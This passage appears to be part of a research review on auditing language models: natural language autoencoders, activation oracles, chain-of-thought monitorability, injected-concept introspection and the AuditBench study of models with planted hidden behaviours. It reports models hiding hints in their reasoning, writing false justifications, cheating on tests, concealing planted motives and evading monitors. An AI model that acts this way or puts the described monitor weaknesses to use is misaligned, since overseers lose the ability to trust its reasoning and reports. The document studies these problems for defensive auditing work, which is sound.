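Because the reconstructor turns text into activations, an investigator can edit an explanation and test how the edit affects the target model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The explanation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, and the model normally ended the couplet with "rabbit".

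They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the explanation, along with related words such as "carrot", which became "cheese". They then reconstructed both versions and used the difference to steer the model at the line break:

$$\Delta = AR(z_{\text{edited}}) - AR(z_{\text{original}}), \qquad h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

When $\alpha$ was 0.5 or more, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". A change half as long as the activation is also a strong intervention.

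The edited explanation contained the word "mouse", so the steering may just have made the model more likely to write that word. In an experiment that avoids this problem, the researchers asked for a random odd number while the system prompt contained code that rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation of a single token and steered with the difference. The model gave odd numbers more often than under a random change of the same kind, although the edit contained no number. However, the underlying behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

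Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the explanation captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker reading, in which the model may respond as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalised, because the edited vector carries the content of the edit. The experiment shows that the state affects the choice, but a belief, a representation of the instructions and a tendency towards certain answers would all respond to the edit in the same way.

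### False details

NLA explanations often include false details. The explanation for one text about Korean historical records mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle that the text did not cite. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model extract claims about the input from many explanations and check them. Broad themes were correct more often than names or quotations, and most false claims were related to the subject.

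The researchers also compared each explanation with those for the preceding tokens. True claims were more likely than false ones to recur, so they give more weight to a claim that appears at several positions. Repetition is weaker evidence than the same number of independent reports, because neighbouring activations come from nearly the same text and the same verbaliser translates them all, so a plausible mistake can also recur.

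The rate of false claims in the explanations stayed roughly flat during training, even though deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a reward for accurate claims about the text. When they used it throughout training, the explanations contained fewer false claims, mainly because they became vague. Using it only for a short final phase made the claims considerably more accurate with little loss elsewhere.

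All these checks compare an explanation with the input text. A verbaliser's accuracy about Korean history may not carry over to claims about the model itself, such as the claim that the model suspects it is being tested.

### One layer at a time

A standard NLA reads a single layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the model, and the content of its explanations depends on which layer is chosen. In a model with a planted motive, explanations from a verbaliser trained just before the midpoint included the motive, but those from others trained at two thirds depth included only the habits that followed from it. Replacing the activation in the couplet outright with the edited reconstruction had no effect in Opus 4.6. In Claude Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" when the researchers used the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

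Bazzani and Mossing studied the problem in Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers. They trained their basic NLA on layer 24, but when they inserted a concept at layer 12, the NLA described it more reliably from layer 12 or 18 than from layer 24. They then built a version that receives 28 layers at once. It detected inserted concepts better than the basic version and did about as well or better on the other tests. But it still has to reconstruct only layer 24, so training rewards it for mentioning something in another layer only if that helps to predict layer 24.

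Compute also limits how many token positions can be read. A verbaliser writes around 500 tokens for each activation, so reading one layer of gpt-oss-120b over a full context would take about 65 million tokens of explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

Averaging the activations over a stretch of text saves money, but whether it works depends on the variable. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, explanations of models with a secret word mentioned the word mostly at the start of the answer, so wider averages made it harder to find. When the model had invented a fact, signs of the invention appeared throughout the invented passage, so averaging made them clearer until the averaged stretch became longer than the passage.

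### Good reconstruction and true explanations

A high FVE shows that the explanation contains enough information to locate the activation. Šekrst and Geld argue that it doesn't show whether the explanation is true. They imagine an explanation that describes a state as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The mention of those words may be enough to reconstruct the activation, in which case the claim about softening bad news could be missing or false without changing the score.

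The editing experiments seem to count against this, because changing a descriptive word changed the reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld reply that the new word moved the estimate to another region, and the objective rewards a word only for where it moves the estimate. The test of the state's role was steering the target model and observing its output. Their point matters when an investigator wants to know whether a model suspects a test, because "the prompt looks like an exam" and "the model suspects a hidden motive" might lead to nearly the same estimate, and the investigator could not use the reconstruction error to choose between them.

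Chalnev independently developed a similar method, whose explanations were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, according to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Linear probes still classified the same activations better than the verbaliser did. An explanation can identify an activation almost uniquely but leave out the property an investigator wants to know about.

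An NLA can also miss a variable that accounts for little of the variance without lowering its FVE much. Suppose a model's suspicion that it is being tested accounts for 1% of the variance in its activations. An NLA with an FVE of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, so it could omit the suspicion every time and still reach that score.

An NLA can also reconstruct activations well by quoting the input. Bazzani and Mossing trained an NLA on 12 consecutive positions, and its explanations repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens word for word, compared with 2.8 for the basic version. This NLA reached an FVE of about 0.8. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text instead of an explanation reached 0.64. Much of a good score may therefore be achievable using only text that the investigator could already read in the transcript.

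Longer training did not always make the explanations more useful. Bazzani and Mossing trained NLAs for 500 steps and tested them along the way. All their measures improved in the first 100 steps. After that, the explanations became worse at indicating when a book was written and at naming a plausible method for a maths problem, even though the reconstruction continued to improve. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that scores on their own tests generally improved over training. Given both results, the FVE is at best a rough guide to progress.

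### Reading the activation or guessing from the text

Oracles and verbalisers are capable language models, so they can work out what text lies near an activation and then answer from that text. Researchers call this text inversion. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) compared verbalising with recovering the input text from the activations and interpreting that text. On some tasks, such as extracting facts about a subject, the second method did about as well as verbalising, even when the recovered text was inaccurate.

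*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested oracles on three tasks where text inversion cannot help, and they performed at or near chance on all three. In one task, the oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model wrote it, and it gave the same few numbers regardless of the problem. In another, the oracle had to predict which of two options the model would choose, and its AUROC was 0.55, according to an online account of the study, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*. The information may have been absent from those activations, so this result alone does not show that the oracle missed it. For sycophancy, a probe on the same activations reached 0.77, but the researchers scored it on its training data.

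When predicting neighbouring tokens in a chain of thought, the oracle scored 0.38 for the next tokens and 0.45 for the previous ones, while a language model given only the input tokens scored 0.30 and 0.20. This is evidence that the oracle can read nearby text from activations, the skill it was trained on most directly. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) changed the training data, the number of layers and how activations were inserted. Their oracles became easier to use, but they describe the gain in capability as marginal.

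Models with a secret word make a better test of verbalisers, because the word never appears in the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing verbalisers, without retraining, to twelve such models, and the explanations contained the word at 14% to 27% of positions. However, the models give hints, so a verbaliser that recovers the hints could guess "moon" or "snow" as a human player would. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of the secret-keeping model, which should remove much of what the text contributes to both. The explanations of the difference still revealed the word for most models.

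Bazzani and Mossing looked for knowledge that a model has but cannot report. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blog author's age, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language, with 32 wordings of each question. For almost every wording, Qwen did better with explanations of its own activations than with the text. The explanations therefore made information usable that Qwen couldn't otherwise report, but the verbaliser may have done some of the inference rather than copying a finished judgement from the activation. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the clues were in the text.

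Verbalisers have been least convincing at explaining why a model behaved as it did. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct option, followed by one with the square beside a wrong option. When Qwen answered wrongly, a judge had to tell from the verbaliser's explanation whether the square had misled it. Scores on this test stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and none of the changes to the method helped. They also cite a later study by Karvonen and three co-authors, in which several activation-based methods, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. An activation may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. Bazzani and Mossing established the correct answers for their own test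 by removing the misleading square and running Qwen again, which requires only black-box access.

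## Written reasoning and self-reports as evidence of internal states

Verbalisers turn activations into English, but reasoning models already write English in their chain of thought, and an investigator can also ask a model for a self-report. Models learn to produce both kinds of text in training, so the text is evidence of an internal state only if that state helped to produce it.

### Why intermediate results pass through the text

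A transformer can do only a fixed number of calculations in a row for each token. In gpt-oss-120b, the limit is 36 layers. Attention brings in results from earlier tokens, but each layer can use only those computed in the layers before it, so a longer prompt doesn't allow a longer chain of dependent steps. To continue past the last layer, the model has to write a token and start another pass.

Suppose gpt-oss-120b is given a task with 50 steps, where each step needs the result of the one before and takes two layers. One pass can complete at most 18 steps, so the model needs at least three passes and must write an intermediate result into the text at least twice. Each token carries no more than 17.6 bits, so a complicated result takes several tokens. For such a task, part of the model's internal state is in the text, where anyone can read it.

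*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases its case for monitoring on this. The position paper has authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and many other organisations. It adds that developers who reward only the final answer put no direct pressure on the reasoning, so the reasoning may contain plans that the model has learned to keep out of its answers. Models that misbehave in tests often write remarks such as "Let's hack" in their reasoning.

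The argument from necessity covers only tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning. Models often write out their reasoning on easier tasks anyway, but Korbak and colleagues regard this as a tendency that future models may lose or override. Even on a hard task, the text may show only the harmless part of the reasoning, because the model performs many layers of calculation to produce each token. Korbak and colleagues also leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning.

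They expected four developments to make written reasoning less reliable as evidence of a model's internal states. Reinforcement learning that rewards only results may let the writing drift from readable English. Developers may also train the reasoning directly, for example to make it shorter, and so weaken its connection to the model's decision. Training the answers can have a similar effect, because the same weights often produce both. New architectures may allow more reasoning steps without text, and models that feed hidden vectors back into themselves, such as Coconut, might not need to write any of their reasoning.

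The last of these has begun to reach leading models. Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI built part of GPT-6 Astra with "recurrent depth", which runs activations through the same layers repeatedly. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wants companies to measure each model's opaque serial depth, roughly the longest chain of steps the model can complete without writing anything down.

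### The hint experiment

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested how much models leave out of their reasoning when the task doesn't force them to write. The experiment used multiple-choice questions from two standard benchmarks, MMLU and GPQA, and had three steps:

1. Ask Claude 3.7 Sonnet or DeepSeek R1 a question and record the answer.
2. Ask the same question with a hint that favours one option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor chose it.
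3. If the answer changes to the hinted option, check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

The change of answer is evidence, independent of the model's own account, that the hint had an effect. *Reasoning for No Reason*, a summary of the experiment, describes six types of hint. Some were innocent, but others were more troubling, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer.

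| Share of cases in which the reasoning mentioned a hint the model had used | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all types of hint | 25% | 39% |
| The type that includes unauthorised access | 41% | 19% |

Reasoning that omitted the hint was substantially longer on average, so the models did not leave hints out for brevity. They also tended to mention hints less on harder questions.

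Anthropic then trained a Claude model on difficult maths and coding problems, expecting it to rely more on its written reasoning and so to mention hints more often. The rate rose at first, by a relative 63% on one benchmark and 41% on the other, but levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do so in over 99% of cases, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. They often wrote a false argument for the wrong option instead.

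These results show that the propensity to write down an influence can be weak, at least in two models from early 2025. They don't contradict the argument from necessity, because the questions were easy enough to answer without written steps.

The results also depend on the scoring method, which counts only explicit mentions of a hint. A hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned, as Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava demonstrated in 2026, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint criterion passed other measures of faithfulness.

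### Faithful accounts and warning signs

A chain of thought is faithful if it correctly describes what led to the answer. Even an incomplete one can be a useful warning sign if reading it helps someone detect a problem. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of its runs, and writes a revealing remark in 60% of those runs and 1% of the rest. In 10,000 runs, 60 remarks accompany misbehaviour and 99 are false alarms. A remark therefore raises the probability of misbehaviour from 1% to 38%, even though 40 of the 100 bad runs contain no remark. If there is no remark, the probability falls only to 0.4%.

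The hint experiment measures faithfulness. A model that mentions only a quarter of the hints it uses gives a poor account of its decisions, but an investigator still learns something from the ones it does mention. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore sets faithfulness aside and scores two aspects of monitorability, legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer).

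The usefulness of written reasoning also depends on the reader. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The UK's AI Security Institute found the opposite in a security simulation, according to Exame. When GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of violations by GPT-6 Astra, it missed 19% of them if it saw only the actions, and 51% if it also saw the full chain of thought.

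OpenAI's system card for the model doesn't give the number of records, so the size of the effect is uncertain. It also doesn't explain the decline, but the reasoning may have supplied plausible excuses for actions that would otherwise have looked suspicious. The institute also warns that models from the same family may have similar blind spots. An investigator can check for both problems by scoring each monitor with and without the reasoning, and by using monitors from more than one developer.

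Written reasoning helps show whether a model suspects a test mainly when the model states that suspicion. In another OpenAI study from November 2026, which Exame also reports, six models wrote that they might be under evaluation in between 57% and 83.7% of attempts at one test. In real sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the figure was between 4.6% and 23.5%. Because models also write such remarks in ordinary use, a remark is better evidence that the model suspects a test than that a test is taking place. The absence of a remark is weaker evidence about either. For example, Donnelly and colleagues' model kept adding the sign § to its answers after it had largely stopped discussing the sign in its reasoning.

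### What changes the value of the text

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) examines how OpenAI's development choices affect how well a model's written reasoning can be monitored. It measures what a model can do without written reasoning and how far the model can shape its reasoning text when instructed to, which is called controllability. A high value on either measure is bad for monitoring, because the model either doesn't need the text or can control what readers see in it.

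| Factor | What changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The model predicts text better | More ability without written reasoning |
| Architecture | Some changes to the design | More ability without written reasoning |
| Reinforcement learning | Further training on rewarded results | Can increase controllability |
| Model-generated data | Training on text written by other models | Can increase controllability |

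Perplexity, the measure of pretraining, is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) reports the logarithm of perplexity, which equals the average loss per token, on the company's internal code. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has reached about 0.76 for recent models. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct next token (the geometric mean) rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for recent models. The article predicts that current alignment auditing methods will degrade further as perplexity falls.

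draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that a base model's perplexity is strongly correlated with what its fine-tuned version can do without written reasoning. This supports the first row of the table. But successive models usually differ in size, data and design as well, so the correlation alone can't show how much of the gain comes from better prediction.

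Models' ability to control their written reasoning has changed quickly. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported controllability rates between 0.1% and 15.4% for the leading models it tested. It also reported that the rate fell more than tenfold in one small open model during reinforcement learning. According to Financial Express's *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, GPT-5.5 Thinking later scored 1.7% on reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. The fall in the small model is the opposite of the November finding on reinforcement learning, so the effect must depend on how developers carry out that training.

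Pachocki and colleagues describe both measures as imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its steps, and being able to follow an instruction about the text doesn't mean a model can hide a plan in it. In some tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors, according to Inc. Russia's report on the study. The researchers still conclude from the two measures together that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

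The evidence for Astra is more direct. OpenAI concludes in its safety overview that the model could evade monitors under adversarial conditions, based mostly on tests that instructed it to do so. The company found no sign that Astra conceals reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, which suggests that the risk is largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning, consistent with the argument from necessity.

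When a model's reasoning has become harder to monitor, developers may also be able to repair some of the damage. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe a training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this as mutual information, or how much knowing the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. The training improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made harder to monitor. In models whose reasoning they had not degraded, it made monitors better at predicting unsafe responses.

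A model could earn a high reward without stating the real cause of its decision. If a hint led it to an answer, a false argument for that answer would still predict the answer well without mentioning the hint. The method may therefore make the reasoning a better warning of what the model will do without making it an accurate explanation of why.

### Injecting a concept and asking about it

A model may also give a plausible self-report without detecting its own internal state. If it answers "yes" when asked whether it suspected a test, it may have inferred from the transcript that suspicion would be reasonable, or relied on the many descriptions of AI behavior in its training data. To rule out both explanations, an investigator needs to ask about an internal state that leaves no trace in the text.

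In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced a way to test a model's self-reports against a known internal state. The investigator adds a vector for a chosen concept to the model's activations, tells the model that such injections may occur, and asks whether it notices one and what it is about. Because the investigator chose the concept, the model's answer can be checked. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept in about 20% of trials. A trial counted only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, because after mentioning it, the model could have inferred the injection from the odd word in its own output.

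Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, get the concept vector by asking a model to "Tell me about" the concept. They take the activation at the last token, subtract the average for many English words, and scale the result to length 1. They then add it at the chosen site, with a strength set relative to the length of the activation there, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did when they steered a model from "rabbit" to "mouse".

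Zou and colleagues also describe two objections to earlier experiments. Hahami and colleagues (2025) showed that when a model is asked only whether something changed, part of the effect is a general shift towards answering yes, which an injection could cause without the model detecting anything. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argued that the behaviour is consistent with a generic anomaly detector, which would respond to anything unusual without representing the model's own state as such.

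The new task makes a bias towards "yes" much less useful. A prompt contains ten labelled tokens, and the researchers either inject a concept at one of them or change nothing. The model has to give the label of the affected token or answer "none". The researchers score only the first token of the reply, so the model can't use its own words as a clue. In half of the settings, they also shuffle the labels to check that the model hasn't just learned to associate labels with positions.

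### The heads that decide what to report

The table shows results averaged over six sets of labels. Guessing randomly among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. The last three rows are about the attention heads involved, which the researchers found by patching.

| | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct position after an injection | 54.5% | 44.3% | 65.9% |
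| Correct "none" without an injection | 89.4% | 62.8% | 87.8% |
| Layers searched for gate heads | 17–23 | 13–16 | 21–28 |
| Layer with the router heads | 24 | 17 | 29 |
| Router heads | 29 and 31 | 24 | 1 and 11 |

These rates were measured under favourable conditions. Zou and colleagues chose the layer and strength that gave the best accuracy on separate calibration data, then kept the 300 concepts that the model located most accurately. Performance also varied with the labels. When the labels were shuffled digits, Llama reported a position for 26 of the 30 prompts in which nothing had changed.

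Two controls make it less likely that the models were merely responding to an unusual word or to the size of the disturbance. When the researchers put the concept's name in the prompt instead of injecting its vector, the models rarely picked that position. Accuracy fell below chance when the researchers injected random vectors of the same length.

The researchers next compared runs with and without an injection. They searched the middle layers for the group of 32 heads whose outputs most affected whether the model reported any position. Giving these "gate heads" their values from an injected run made the model report positions when there was no injection. Giving them their values from a clean run made it answer "none" more often after an injection. The 32 heads make up 2.8% to 4.2% of each model's heads.

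One or two "router heads" in a later layer mainly affect which position the model names. After an injection, they attend more strongly to the token right after the affected one. When the researchers redirected this attention to a different position, the models' most frequent answer changed to that position, though the effect was weaker in Gemma.

A further experiment combined the gate heads' values from an injection at one position with the router heads' values from an injection at another. The models named the router heads' position in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in only 3% to 5%. The two groups' roles overlap, since both can affect how often a model reports anything. Macar and colleagues (2026) had already found a similar two-stage arrangement, but they used a trained approximation of the model rather than its own heads.

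### Information that the model does not report

A model can have the relevant information and still answer "none" because of its gate heads. In injected runs, the researchers set the gate heads to their clean values but kept the router heads at their injected values. The router heads still supplied the location, but all three models answered "none" much more often than in ordinary injected runs. A denial therefore doesn't show that the information is missing from the activations.

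Activations in earlier layers can also show whether a model will report an injection, even when its location becomes clear only in a later layer. At the last token of the prompt, middle-layer activations differed between runs that ended in "none" and runs that ended in a position. The ten injection positions formed distinct groups only at the later layer that contains the router heads. Probing that token for the location one layer earlier would have found little, although other tokens already carried the disturbance.

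The size of the disturbance only partly explains why models locate some concepts more accurately than others. For the concepts they located more accurately, the main change in what the gate heads read was only 1.08 to 1.22 times as large as for the others, but the heads' queries, which determine what they attend to, responded to that change 1.20 to 1.80 times as strongly. Removing the five largest components of each gate head's response reduced the frequency of position reports almost as much as removing the whole contribution from changed values. A model may therefore report one state and miss another of similar size because its heads respond more strongly to the first.

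The experiments used three models of up to 12 billion parameters, each with one injection layer and one injection strength. Zou and colleagues do not establish whether the same heads contribute to longer replies, unprompted remarks, or reports of other disturbances. A suspicion that a model forms while reading a prompt might affect its answer through a different mechanism.

### When a report is caused by the state it describes

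Zou and colleagues adopt four criteria for introspection that Lindsey proposed. A model's report of an internal state must be accurate, and it must be grounded, meaning it would change if the state changed. The state's influence on the report must be internal, so that the model doesn't learn about the state by reading its own output. Finally, the model must have a metacognitive representation, meaning it represents the state as something to report and doesn't merely convert it into words.

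The last criterion rules out a simple case. Suppose an investigator injects the concept "bread" and the model says it is thinking about bread. The report is accurate and depends on the injection, but the vector may only have raised the probability of the word "bread". In the task with ten positions, a vector for "bread" has no obvious connection with the label "6", so the model needs another step to get from the injection to the answer. The gate and router heads are evidence of that step. They don't settle the objection about anomaly detection, because the model never has to identify the concept. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal anomaly counts as introspection if the report meets the other conditions.

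To apply the criteria to a model's suspicion that it is being tested, the investigator runs the model twice on exactly the same text. Both times, the text asks whether the model suspected a test, but in one run the investigator first removes the suspicion from the activations. If the answer changes from "yes" to "no", the report depends on something that the intervention altered. To make sure that the intervention didn't just affect words such as "evaluation", the investigator could have the model answer with arbitrary letters and reverse their meanings in half of the runs. Answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions should stay the same.

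Heidari and colleagues' steering experiment does not meet this standard. Pushing activations towards "evaluation" made some models write about tests, but a direction that only makes such words more likely would have the same effect. A stricter test requires white-box access and a direction that represents the model's suspicion that it is being tested. The investigator therefore has to find that direction by some other method before using it to check the self-report.

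## Comparing channels on models with planted behaviours

Researchers have tested most of these methods on different models and with different measures of success, so the scores don't show which channel helps an investigator most. To compare channels directly, they can give the same investigator different tools for examining models with planted behaviours, and count how often it correctly identifies the planted behaviour with each.

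### The AuditBench models

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared channels on 56 models fine-tuned from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost every conversation, while others appear only in particular circumstances. For example, some models give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treat everyone else normally. Others hide messages about AI welfare in their output only when the context suggests they are generating training data.

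The researchers planted every behaviour in two ways. For half of the models, they had another language model act out the behaviour and trained the models on 6,000 of its conversations, half of which began with ordinary requests. They trained the other models on 40,000 invented documents about an AI model that has the behaviour.

At this stage, the models trained on conversations confessed on about 9% of test prompts, and those trained on documents on about 51%. The researchers therefore trained every model not to confess, in one of two ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitated conversations from which they had removed any confession. In KTO, a method that learns from examples marked as good or bad, the confessions also served as bad examples. KTO was more effective, and in the first release it left confession rates of about 1% and 2%. The 14 behaviours, two ways of planting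 them and two kinds of training against confession give 56 combinations.

About 11% of the KTO training pairs used for that first release, in March 2026, trained the model to write a user's message where its own reply should have been. The KTO models then invented user messages in their conversations with the investigator. The researchers corrected the data, retrained these models and repeated all the experiments. The AuditBench results below come from the corrected version, except for the confession rates.

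### The investigator and its tools

The investigator is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025. It can always set a system prompt and hold conversations with the target. It keeps a log and a list of suspected behaviours, and finishes with up to ten guesses. A run succeeds if another language model judges that any of these guesses describes the planted behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools, or 896 runs per set.

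In ordinary chat the target plays the assistant, which is the role in which it learned not to confess. Most of the black-box tools take it out of that role:

- With prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the target's reply, such as "The goal I have to hide is", and the target continues from there.
- With user sampling, the target writes the user's next message instead of the assistant's. It tends to invent the kind of user that its training data contained.
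- With text completion, the target continues a piece of raw text that has no conversation format at all.

Each of these tools also has a version in which a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied starting points, runs the target on all of them and returns the results together. The investigator can give this helper model a hint about what to look for. Another black-box tool, the automated auditing program Petri, runs the target through a standard set of scenarios and returns summaries of the 50 most suspicious conversations.

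Two of the five white-box tools steer the target, one towards honesty and one towards the state that a revealing prefill produces. The other three are sparse autoencoder features, the logit lens and an activation oracle, each applied to the target's activations on 50 fixed prompts. Their raw output was too long and noisy for an agent to use, so the researchers added filters.

### Success rates and how they depend on the target

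| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that named the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Text completion with a helper | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three tools with a helper clearly beat ordinary chat. The order of the second and third means little, because a gap of 1.6 points could be due to chance with 896 runs each.

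The white-box tools helped mainly on the easiest targets, the document-trained models with supervised fine-tuning against confession, where they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They gave little or no improvement on the other targets. Even on the easiest targets, the black-box tools with a helper did better than the white-box tools.

However, the advantage of those black-box tools also depends on the target. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded on 51.3% of runs with the easiest targets and 22.2% with the hardest, which were the conversation-trained models with KTO. On the hardest targets, nine of the twelve tools did worse than ordinary chat, and the best did 2.1 points better. Completion with a helper gained 22.5 points on average across four equally sized groups of targets, so its average gain on the three easier groups must have been at least 29 points. An auditor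 whose model resembled the hardest targets would have almost no reason to prefer any of the tools to ordinary chat.

Text completion also suits models that learned their behaviour from documents, because the task is to produce more text of that kind. A behaviour that arose by accident during training would probably not be described in thousands of documents.

The scoring is also lenient. Every target has a planted behaviour, and an agent is not penalised for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right. It can therefore raise its score by listing common faults of AI models, while in a real audit someone would have to check all ten guesses.

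Prompts and internal signals can lead to the same discovery. Some models, for example, express scepticism about AI regulation, but only when a conversation turns to specific legislation. In the easiest group, ordinary chat exposed this in 1 of 16 runs. Sparse autoencoder features raised that to 8, activation oracles to 14, and completion and prefilling with a helper each to 15. The internal signals pointed to the topic of regulation, and the agent then asked about it.

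None of the white-box tools helped with the models that praise Anthropic's researchers. With user sampling and a helper, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 on the conversation-trained version, both with SFT. When made to write a user's message, these models invented users who worked at Anthropic, which showed the agent what kind of user to imitate. If a tool reads activations only on 50 fixed prompts, those prompts may never put the model in the relevant state.

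### Evidence that the agent failed to use

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked what the tools' outputs contained without an agent. In one test, a language model saw a tool's output and made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. In another, a judge who already knew the behaviour decided whether each output was strong evidence for it. Some tools that did well in these tests did not help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this mismatch the tool-to-agent gap.

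This is partly because the agent neglected good tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. On behaviours that completion with a helper reliably exposed, the agent with the plain version succeeded in only about 15% of runs. The model responded to the method in the same way in both cases, but the helper ensured that enough prompts were tried.

Other tools distracted the agent from better strategies. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with only ordinary chat, and half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, which may be why honesty steering did much worse than no extra tool.

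Recognising evidence is also easier than working out what it means. For models that cheat on programming problems by writing the expected test results into their code, the sparse autoencoder returned features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding. A judge who knows the answer would count those features as good evidence, but the agent had to think of this kind of cheating before it could see their relevance. Scores from such a judge therefore overstate how much someone who doesn't know what to look for would learn from a channel.

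AuditBench did not include natural language autoencoders, but one researcher tried them on its models and posted the results on an online forum. The 84 models tested were the usual 56 combinations plus 28 that had not been trained against confession. When the test asked for guesses and used explanations from the tokens that the autoencoder reconstructed worst, the score was 0.40 without that training, 0.31 after SFT and zero after KTO. With a judge who knew the behaviour, the score was 0.08 after KTO and 0.18 without it.

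Training against confession may therefore weaken a white-box signal as well as the model's own admissions. The test was small, though, with five runs per model and one base model. It also used the autoencoder as a passive source of text, so nobody could ask a follow-up question or choose where to look next.

### The auditing game with a hidden motive

Natural language autoencoders did better in a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced in 2025. The researchers invented 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and taught a model about them. They then trained the model to exploit these biases and conceal that it was doing so. The investigator has to find the motive behind the model's odd habits. In the original game, three of four human teams succeeded.

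Fraser-Taliente and colleagues played a version of this game with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator and a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 as the target. The target was trained on invented documents about a University of Oxford study that catalogued the biases, then trained further to act on 47 of them. To win, the investigator had to establish in its report that the target knew of the biases as a documented phenomenon.

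According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with an autoencoder and no access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Without the autoencoder, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the target model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read an explanation of the model's activations that mentioned known reward-model biases.

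A success rate of 13% is more useful if an auditor can repeat the investigation. With ten independent runs, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.87¹⁰, or about 75%, compared with at most 26% at a rate of 3%. Someone would still have to distinguish the correct report from the wrong ones.

The game favoured the autoencoder in some ways. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started the verbaliser from a copy of the target, so its weights already carried the content of the Oxford documents, although the verbaliser's training data contained none of them. This is a realistic choice for a developer auditing its own model. But the documents also named the motive, and an accidental motive would have no such name. The researchers had also extended an earlier grading scheme to credit evidence from inside the model, because they found that the earlier scheme undervalued reports based on that evidence.

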